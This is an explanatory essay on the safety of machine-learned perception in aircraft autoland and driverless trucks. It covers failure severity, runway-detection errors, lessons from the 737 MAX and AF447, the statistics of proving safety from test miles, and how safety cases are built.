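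The same error can fall into different severity classes, depending on what surrounds the learned component. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), from a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration, classifies the failures of Daedalean's camera landing system both for when it advises a pilot and for when the aircraft lands itself. Wrong guidance that the system fails to flag is major with a pilot, who can look at the runway and correct the path, but catastrophic without one, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. On the scale used for airliners, the allowed probability of a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times lower than that of a major one. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the autonomous version needs an independent monitor that checks the guidance against other sensors.

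These ratings depend on favourable assumptions, including that the pilot is flying in daylight and clear weather. In the autonomous version, losing the guidance altogether is rated minor if the aircraft detects the loss, because the aircraft is assumed to have another way to land. An aircraft that uses a camera because the airport has no landing equipment may have no other way to land.

### From a misread runway to a crash

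Suppose an airliner is approaching at 140 knots, or 72 metres a second, on the usual three-degree descent, and a camera system is guiding the autopilot. One network draws a box around the runway and another finds the runway's corners. Ordinary geometry then converts the corners into the aircraft's position. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, use this design as the basis for a public set of runway images, which covers the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway. If the aircraft is aiming for a point about 300 metres past the start of the runway, it has this much time:

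| Distance before the runway | Height | Time until it reaches the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 330 m | 88 s |
| 2,500 m | 147 m | 39 s |
| 1,000 m | 68 m | 18 s |
| 280 m | 31 m | 8 s |

The camera system might pick the wrong runway. Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, but the first version of their data set contained only single-runway airports. The new version treats a runway as a proper target if, among other conditions, the aircraft is within three degrees of its centreline. At 6,000 metres away, three degrees is 314 metres to either side. San Francisco has parallel runways about 230 metres apart, so an aircraft lined up with one would also be within the limit for the other until it was about 4,400 metres away. The image alone cannot show which runway the controller has assigned. Training limits also don't work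 as sharp boundaries, since a detector that learned only from runways within the limits still found more than half of those just outside them.

Human crews make similar mistakes. In 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away. An autonomous aircraft would need a separate check to trigger such a climb.

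The system might also find the right runway but misjudge the aircraft's position. If it places the aircraft too high, the autopilot will descend below the proper path. Two kilometres from the touchdown point, an aircraft on a 1.8-degree path is 63 metres up, compared with 105 metres on the proper path, and has much less margin over trees, masts and rising ground. The LARD 2.0 limits include paths as shallow as 1.8 degrees, so a monitor that checked only those limits would raise no alarm. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that the calculated position becomes more sensitive to small errors in the image at low altitude. Accuracy can therefore get worse when little time is left to correct the descent.

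Just before touchdown, the autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, which is called the flare. Without a flare, this aircraft would hit the runway while descending at 3.8 metres a second. Manufacturers design airliner landing gear for about 3 metres a second at maximum landing weight. A flare that starts at a height of 9 metres and slows the descent by 0.75 metres a second every second reduces the vertical speed at touchdown to about 0.8 metres a second. If the camera system overestimates the height by 5 metres, the flare starts at 4 metres and the wheels hit at 2.9 metres a second. If it overestimates by 9 metres, the flare never starts and the wheels hit at 3.8 metres a second. Most hard landings kill nobody, but in Moscow in 2019 an airliner's landing gear broke in a series of hard bounces, and the resulting fire killed 41 people.

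The remedy for any of these errors is to abandon the landing and climb. The height lost before the aircraft starts to climb follows the same formula as a truck's stopping distance, with the rate of descent in place of road speed. If the aircraft can change its vertical speed by one metre a second every second, a pilot who reacts in two seconds loses about 15 metres, one who takes four seconds loses 22, and one who takes ten loses 45. An aircraft 280 metres before the runway is 31 metres up, so a pilot who takes ten seconds would hit the ground. Engines that are slow to reach full power would increase all three losses.

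Checks that do not rely on the camera are the most likely to break this chain. Satellite navigation would show that the aircraft was lined up with a runway 230 metres from the right one, unless someone was jamming the signal. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, would reveal an overestimated height before the flare. Automatic landing systems already use one for this purpose. A pilot looking out of the window is a good check in clear weather but a poor one in fog, which blocks the view of both the pilot and the camera.

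Valentin and colleagues propose a check that needs no other sensor. It rejects the network's output if the points the network found could not all belong to a runway of the known shape. Four corners provide eight measurements, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, so only two are left to reveal an inconsistency. Using more points would help, but the check would still accept a parallel runway of the same size, because its corners also fit the known shape.

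### The 737 MAX and Air France 447

No learned system flies airliners, so the closest record of deaths comes from conventional automation. The accidents below involved no machine learning, only rules that engineers had written.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

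Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prevented it from relying on one sensor.

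The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* cites the crashes as a warning against automation that sidelines pilots and gives them too little information. The association represents pilots and has an interest in that conclusion, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Pilots have a mixed record as a backup. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

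The danger on Air France flight 447 began when the automation stopped. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost their protection against stalling. A pilot pulled the nose up until the wings could no longer hold the aircraft in the air. The speed readings recovered within about a minute and the aircraft was still capable of flying, but the crew did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. Even so, the crew had far more time than they would have had on a landing approach.

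French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew had caused the stall by mishandling the sensor problem, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge faulted the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes that the pilots' actions were part of. Lawyers for the families had argued that the companies knew about the sensor problem and that the pilots had not been trained to handle it at high altitude. Both companies have denied criminal liability, and Airbus said it would appeal. Pilot error and poor preparation can both be true explanations, so a developer who relies on a pilot as the fallback has to plan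 for both.

Much of this applies to learned systems. A neural network that misreads camera images can misdirect a powerful autopilot, just as a bad sensor misdirected MCAS. Safety analysts can again overestimate how fast pilots react. A network that switches itself off in bad weather makes the crew take over when the aircraft is hardest to fly.

But a learned system is harder to repair. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and reviewers could read the new rules. Engineers usually have to retrain a faulty network, then test whether retraining has caused new errors. A network can also be wrong while every sensor is working, whereas MCAS needed a false sensor reading to cause these crashes. We can't tell from these accidents how often a learned system would fail, or how many crashes conventional automation has prevented.

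### Errors that come from learning

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) studied a network that used images from a wing-mounted camera to keep a simulated Cessna Caravan on the centreline of a runway. From one starting point in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the researchers covered the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From another starting point, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but left the runway at night because the network could not detect the centreline properly. Restricting the system to daytime or to night-time operation would therefore have prevented only one of these failures. Random testing took an average of 145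 simulations to produce the marking error once.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020) tested a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position as it taxis. The network's errors varied with the time of day, cloud and shadows, and it failed even in some bright, clear scenes. When the researchers replaced its estimates with the aircraft's true position, all the failures they had found disappeared, so the failures came from the estimates and not from the steering software.

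Runway detectors are sensitive to similar changes. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested a small detector on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in its training data. It was wrong on about 20% of them by a strict standard for locating the runway. The heaviest artificial fog raised the error rate to 29%, the strongest brightening to 61% and the heaviest noise to 82%. This was a demonstration model, so a commercial system should do much better. Three runtime monitors together caught about half of the errors on the unaltered images, but they also rejected nearly 40% of the images the detector had got right.

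Ten images taken within a second show the same runway in the same fog, so if the system misreads one, it will probably misread the others too. Taking many images therefore helps less than it would if the errors were independent. In that case, with a 20% chance of error per image, the system would misread all ten only about once in ten million times.

A network may also give no warning that it is wrong. Many networks output a confidence score, but they learn to produce it from their training images. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be badly wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar images. Images that look ordinary to a person can still be unfamiliar to a network. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on runway images from four other sources.

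Developers cannot list every unfamiliar situation in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that it can be easy to set a range for a single condition, such as altitude, but almost impossible to define beforehand how some conditions affect one another, especially if they depend on the weather.

Adding a second network protects against these errors only if the two networks rarely fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment with conventional software, in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than expected by chance. Networks that learn from similar images have even more in common than those programs did. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems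 Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that developers cannot assume errors are independent even when the networks use different sources of data, although its results do not directly cover sensors as different as cameras and radar. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that it is hard both to build learned components that are truly different and to estimate how many shared errors the differences prevent.

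Even a small overlap between two networks' errors can make them fail together too often. Suppose each network gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 100,000 flight hours. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit for a catastrophic failure. If just 1% of the errors affected both networks, they would fail together about once in ten million hours, 100 times too often. To meet the limit, they could share no more than about one error in 10,000. A single network would have to fly a billion hours to produce 10,000 errors to examine.

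## Setting a safety target and working out what test miles can show

No truck or aircraft is perfectly safe, so a developer has to set a limit on acceptable risk before gathering evidence that its system stays within it. The limit also determines how much evidence the developer needs, which for fatal crashes can be hundreds of times more than any driverless truck fleet has collected.

### Five possible targets

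The easiest target to explain is that a driverless vehicle should be no worse than the average human driver. A truck that meets it makes the road no more dangerous than the human-driven truck it replaces, and human drivers' safety is fairly easy to measure from public crash and mileage records. But the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the US insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn that beating the average does not by itself make a driverless vehicle safe, because the average reflects how people actually drive and not how well they could.

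Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, the careful and competent human driver. This is closer to what the public expects of a professional, and a developer cannot excuse a crash by pointing out that a drunk driver would also have crashed. But nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers. The standard therefore works better for judging a single situation, such as whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside a queue of cars outside a school.

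A developer could instead aim for a system that is safer than human drivers by a stated margin, such as half as many fatal crashes per mile. The margin leaves room for errors in the comparison and for a fault that appears in every truck after release. But its size is somewhat arbitrary, and a large margin could keep off the road a system that already drives better than people.

British safety law requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies. Fitting a $10,000 sensor to each of 1,000 trucks would cost $10 million. US transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so if the sensors would prevent one death over the trucks' working lives, the developer would have to fit them, even if the trucks were already as safe as the average driver. The drawback is that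 a crash rate can't show whether a company has complied, so a reviewer has to go through each hazard and each measure the company rejected.

Aviation regulators ask for an equivalent level of safety, meaning that a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. This protects aviation's very good safety record, but it also makes the target hard to meet, because an airliner with one pilot or none has to be as safe as one flown by two trained pilots is now.

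These targets can be combined. For a driverless truck, it would be sensible to require the fleet to be at least as safe as human truck drivers on the same roads, to judge its behaviour in individual tests against a careful and competent driver, and to apply the reasonably practicable rule to every hazard the developer knows about. Only the first is a rate that test miles can check.

### Choosing the comparator

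Some roads are much more dangerous than others. On US interstates, roughly half as many people die per mile driven as on US roads overall. A driverless truck could have fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average truck nationwide and still have more than human-driven trucks on its own route. City streets vary even more. According to Waymo, human drivers in the areas where it operates are involved in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A driverless car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have 54% more than human drivers in Phoenix and 55% fewer than those in San Francisco.

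Estimates of the human crash rate in the same city can also differ widely. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put San Francisco's at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate. They counted police-recorded crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The reporting adjustment raises the rate by a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap probably comes from the weighting by location. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than people in San Francisco by the IIHS method and 90% fewer by Waymo's own, although the two figures cover different periods.

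A developer should compare its truck with human-driven tractor-trailers on the same highways in similar conditions. Comparing it with all drivers would set a lower standard of driving, because US truck drivers need a commercial licence, have to take drug tests, may work only limited hours, and face a blood alcohol limit half that for car drivers. It would also mix the effect of the driver with that of the vehicle, because a truck does more damage than a car in the same crash. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association has asked the US Department of Transportation for "context-aware comparators", according to Land Line's *OOIDA tells regulators to pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle hype* (2025). The term presumably means something similar.

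Limiting the comparison to human drivers in newer vehicles seems to matter less. Waymo reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Developers also have to decide whether to count every crash or only those their vehicle caused. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports zero collisions attributed to its system over 100,000 driverless miles, a figure that depends on who assigns the blame. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they compared with human driving. Counting all crashes on both sides, they found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, but the reduction would have appeared to be 95% if they had compared only those 10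 with all the human drivers' crashes.

Outsiders who try to assign blame usually depend on the operator's account. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and they write the descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of them. Counting every crash, regardless of fault, avoids this problem and also gives a system credit for defensive driving, such as leaving room for a car that cuts in.

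### What miles without a fatal crash can prove

If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

When a fleet has a clean record, statisticians rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of that record. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives λ*N* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound on the rate is therefore

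$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

To use this for trucks, we need the rate of fatal crashes with human drivers. *Hit the Road, Mac* (Farrah, 2026), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the autonomous vehicle industry, gives 5,969 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2022. Large trucks cover roughly 330 billion miles a year in the United States, so there are about 1.8 deaths per 100 million truck miles. The rate of fatal crashes is a little lower because some crashes kill more than one person, and 1.5 per 100 million miles is a reasonable round figure.

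At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than human truck drivers. At a rate of 1.8, it would need 167 million miles. If the human rate on interstates were half of 1.5, the fleet would need 400 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a fleet matches safer drivers. Showing that a fleet has at most half the overall human rate would also take 400 million miles.

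California requires developers to drive far less, 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, according to the Los Angeles Times. If nobody dies in that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 600 per 100 million miles, or 400 times the human rate. An average truck driver would have a 99.3% chance of covering the distance without a fatal crash, and a system 100 times as deadly would still have a 47% chance. The requirement may well expose common faults, but it can't show that a truck is no more likely to kill than a human driver.

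A single fatal crash raises the requirement considerably.

| Fatal crashes during the test | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show parity at 1.5 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 200 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 316 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 420 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 517 million |

A fleet with half of human drivers' fatal crash rate has only a 22% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A developer who promises to release a truck only after 200 million miles without a fatal crash may therefore reject a truck that is safer than the drivers it would replace.

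Kalra and Paddock made this argument about cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

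Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now larger than the one in their example. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the firm building Aurora's trucks hopes to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. If 1,000 trucks each drove 500 miles a day, they would cover 200 million miles in 400 days. But unless they all carried safety drivers, the trucks would already have been released, so this evidence would come too late to inform that decision.

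For aircraft, the amount of test flying required is impractical. To show that a catastrophic failure condition stays within its limit of one in a billion flight hours, an airline fleet would need to fly 3 billion hours without one, which would take 1,000 airliners 1,000 years. Showing that a new way of operating airliners matches their overall accident record would take fewer hours. If airliners have one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours, the new method would need 30 million hours without a fatal accident. That would take the same fleet ten years, which is still far too long for a trial.

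Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached this conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the falling rate at which testers find bugs still takes far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. Running several separately written programs together and assuming that they fail independently doesn't reduce the testing needed, because engineers would have to test that assumption at the same tiny failure rates.

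### What driverless fleets' records show

Only Waymo has driven enough miles for its crash rate to be informative. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that most companies do not disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The two newest comparisons with human drivers both exclude freeways.

| | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
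|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes a person would probably report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | The same | Non-fatal injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Injury crashes | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | The same | Crashes that set off an airbag | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo | The same | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

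The intervals for Waymo's own figures are calculated from the crash counts those figures imply (183, 80 and 3), taking the human rate as exact. They account only for chance, not for a poorly matched human benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues had to make the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers comparable by hand. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report even trivial contacts, while people often do not report real crashes. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents and excluded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred under manual driving. For each of the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and answered yes or maybe for only 22%. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars, and studies using insurance claims and other methods have also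 found large reductions.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The comparison was also imperfectly matched, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

No Waymo had a fatal crash in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. An average human driver would have had a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so Waymo's record is only weak evidence that its cars kill less often than human drivers do.

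Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant one. This may be overcautious. At the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Any fatal crashes in Waymo's data are among its three serious ones. The upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate would be below the human rate only if at most one of them was fatal. The IIHS rate also includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses, so a fair comparison might need more miles.

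Empty cars make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger. Jang, who studied reports from all operators, found that empty vehicles explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved and airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied. The airbag result, an 82% reduction, is the better evidence because empty seats cannot explain it.

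Driverless trucks have no comparable record. Aurora's trucks have driven about 500,000 driverless miles, roughly what California requires at a single testing stage and 1/400 of what the company would need to show parity on fatal crashes. In testimony, the industry cited more than 145 million autonomous miles driven by members of its trade association up to May 2025, but this total combines many companies and includes passenger cars, so it can't substitute for driverless truck miles.

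### Why robotaxi results do not carry over to trucks

Some of what makes Waymo's cars safer should help trucks too. Software does not get tired, drunk or distracted, as human truck drivers sometimes do. But a truck needs more distance to stop than a car, can roll over when it swerves, and runs different software. All the Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison happened on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, whereas Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 mph.

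Much of Waymo's advantage also comes from avoiding collisions between vehicles at intersections, which rarely happen on interstates. These would have made up 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided, and its rate of them was 96% below the human rate. Its rate of front-to-rear injury crashes, which are common on highways, was only 48% lower.

Most of those front-to-rear crashes probably involved another driver running into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind and 2 in which the Waymo hit the car ahead. Jang found a similar pattern across operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. This is encouraging for software that has to avoid stopped cars, but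 being hit from behind on an interstate is also a serious danger.

Removing the driver from a truck also protects fewer people per crash than removing the only person in a car, because truck occupants make up only about one in six deaths in large-truck crashes. Most of the others killed are in cars.

### Less severe crashes, near misses and simulation

Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so a developer can learn about them sooner. Farrah reports that 114,552 large trucks were in injury crashes in 2023, or about 0.35 per million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 8.6 million miles without an injury crash to show parity with human drivers, compared with 200 million for fatal crashes. Even this is far more than any driverless truck fleet has driven so far. An average human truck driver has an 84% chance of driving 500,000 miles without an injury crash.

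Using injury data to draw conclusions about deaths requires assuming that a driverless truck's injury crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's. Human truck drivers have about 23 injury crashes for each fatal one. If a driverless truck had half as many injury crashes per mile, but more than one in 12 of them was fatal, it would have more fatal crashes per mile than a human driver. This is quite possible, because a system could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic and still occasionally hit a stopped car without braking.

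The definition of a less severe crash also matters. Researchers often count crashes that led to a tow, but operators may tow a driverless vehicle just because it cannot restart by itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Counting every tow made backing crashes seem to be about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe backing crashes remained.

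Near misses are even more frequent. One measure of how close they come is the time to collision, the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the truck is closing on it. A truck travelling at 29 metres a second towards a stopped car 58 metres away has two seconds left, which is too little time to stop. Engineers can record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit a statistical curve to the worst cases, and estimate how often the time would reach zero, meaning a collision.

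This works only if crashes are worse versions of the near misses. If the truck usually brakes a little late but occasionally fails to detect a car at all, engineers cannot use the late braking to estimate how often it will fail to detect one. The record may also be incomplete, because a truck cannot log how close it came to an object it did not detect. Engineers therefore need another way to find near misses, such as a second set of sensors or people checking the video. If a safety driver took over, engineers also have to work out what the truck would have done otherwise.

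Simulation can supply dangerous situations much faster than the road. A developer can divide driving into types of situation and add up the risk:

$$\text{fatal crashes per mile} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

Here *f* is how often a situation occurs per mile and *p* is the chance that it ends in a fatal crash. Suppose a truck meets a stopped car in its lane once every 10,000 miles, and the developer wants this situation to contribute no more than a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes. Then *p* must be below 1.5 in 100,000. By the 3/N rule, the truck would have to get through 200,000 different encounters without a fatal crash. That would take 2 billion miles on the road, but it is feasible in simulation.

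The accuracy of the result depends on whether simulated camera, radar and lidar readings trigger the same errors as real ones, whether simulated drivers react as real ones do, and whether the developer knows how often each situation occurs. Most importantly, any situation missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Closed-track tests and comparisons with recorded drives can check the simulated readings and drivers, but nobody can check for every missing situation.

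Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it would avoid many human mistakes. But human crashes include no examples of mistakes that only software makes, such as losing track of a pedestrian whenever it reclassifies her.

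### Why a software update weakens old mileage

The 3/N rule assumes that the rate stays constant, which is hard to defend if the software keeps changing. If a fleet drove 200 million miles without a fatal crash, split equally among 20 software versions, the newest version would have only 10 million. Those miles alone give an upper bound of 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate. Counting all 200 million means assuming that none of the updates made the truck more dangerous.

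Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers commonly group different versions of car safety technology. The combined total is reasonable for measuring its service's effect so far. It does not show that the next release is safe, and Waymo says it uses a separate process to decide that.

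In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so the updates over that period do not seem to have made driving worse overall. But an average can hide a new fault in a rare situation, where a fatal error is most likely to go unnoticed.

Test miles driven before a software update are stronger evidence about the new version if the developer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A change to how a truck enters a depot should not affect its braking on a highway if the two functions are separate in the software. Engineers cannot assume this separation when they retrain a perception network, because retraining can change how the network responds to objects unrelated to the update. They can run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examine every difference, but recordings contain few of the rare events that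 matter most.

New hardware raises the same problem. Aurora's second-generation trucks have new sensors and computers and use a different truck model, the International LT. All the driverless miles Aurora had driven by the end of June 2026 came before it launched these trucks. To count those miles towards the new trucks' record, Aurora would have to show that the new sensors detect at least as much as the old ones and that the new model brakes and steers at least as well.

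## Building the safety case for a driverless truck

Before release, test miles alone cannot show that a driverless truck is safe enough, so a developer has to combine them with track tests, simulation, engineering analysis and rules about when the truck may drive. In the safety case, the developer explains why all of this together shows that the truck is acceptably safe. *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, a paper from Aurora (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia". For example, a million simulated miles mean little until the developer says which claim they support.

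### From the operating domain to a signature

The developer starts by defining the operating domain, because every later claim applies only within it. "Highways in Texas" is too vague. The definition has to cover speeds, hours, weather, road surfaces and trailers, and what the truck does as it nears the limits of the domain.

Next, engineers list the hazards. They go through each function of the truck and ask what would happen if it failed, acted late or acted when it shouldn't. Then they add hazards that involve no failure, using crash records, test drives and brainstorming. The list might include the truck closing on a stopped car it has not detected, and the truck braking hard for a car that isn't there. Engineers have to consider these two together, since a more sensitive detector makes the first less likely but can make the second more likely.

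The developer then states the top claim, usually that the truck is acceptably safe in its operating domain. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition, such as a maximum rate of fatal crashes, or nobody can show that the claim is false. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) defines it as reducing risk enough that an activity poses no significant risk to anyone, but gives no numerical limit.

Engineers split the top claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough to test. Together, the subclaims must be enough to establish the top claim. If a team splits "the truck avoids stopped vehicles" into only detecting the vehicle and braking, it leaves out identifying which lane the vehicle is in. The truck could then pass every test and still hit a stopped vehicle.

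Many teams draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering group, academics and engineers who already used the notation wrote the first version of its standard between 2007 and 2011. Rectangles show claims, parallelograms show the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, and circles show evidence. Another common format, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, serves the same purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows engineers to work down from the top claim or up from evidence they already have. Working upwards is quicker for a company with years of test data, but the team may be tempted to claim only what that data supports.

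The team should write down how much evidence a subclaim needs before attaching any to it. Otherwise, the team can lower the standard after seeing the results.

Somebody then has to look for reasons the argument could be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. A tester may have seen the truck miss a parked trailer, which directly contradicts a claim in the argument. Or the evidence may be weak because every car in the test was clean and white. The team records each doubt beside the claim it threatens, then resolves it by collecting more evidence, changing the truck or narrowing the operating domain. If the team can do none of these, a named person may accept the remaining risk and write down why.

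The last step is signing the safety case. The person who signs it needs the power to delay the launch, and preferably their bonus should not depend on the launch date.

### What each standard contributes

US law does not require truck developers to follow the main standards for automated driving, but many use them to decide what their safety cases should contain.

| Standard | What it covers | Current edition |
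|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing has broken | First, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, including learned components | First, 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and monitoring of a complete Level 3 or 4 system | First, 2025 |
| UL 4600 | What a safety case has to address | Third, 2023 |

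Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily someone could avoid it. The ratings give a safety integrity level from A to D. Brakes that do not respond on a highway are a level D hazard for a driverless truck because people could die, the truck spends most of its time on highways, and nobody is aboard to steer around an obstacle. The usual limit for random hardware failures at level D is one failure per 100 million hours, or 6.5 billion miles at 65 mph.

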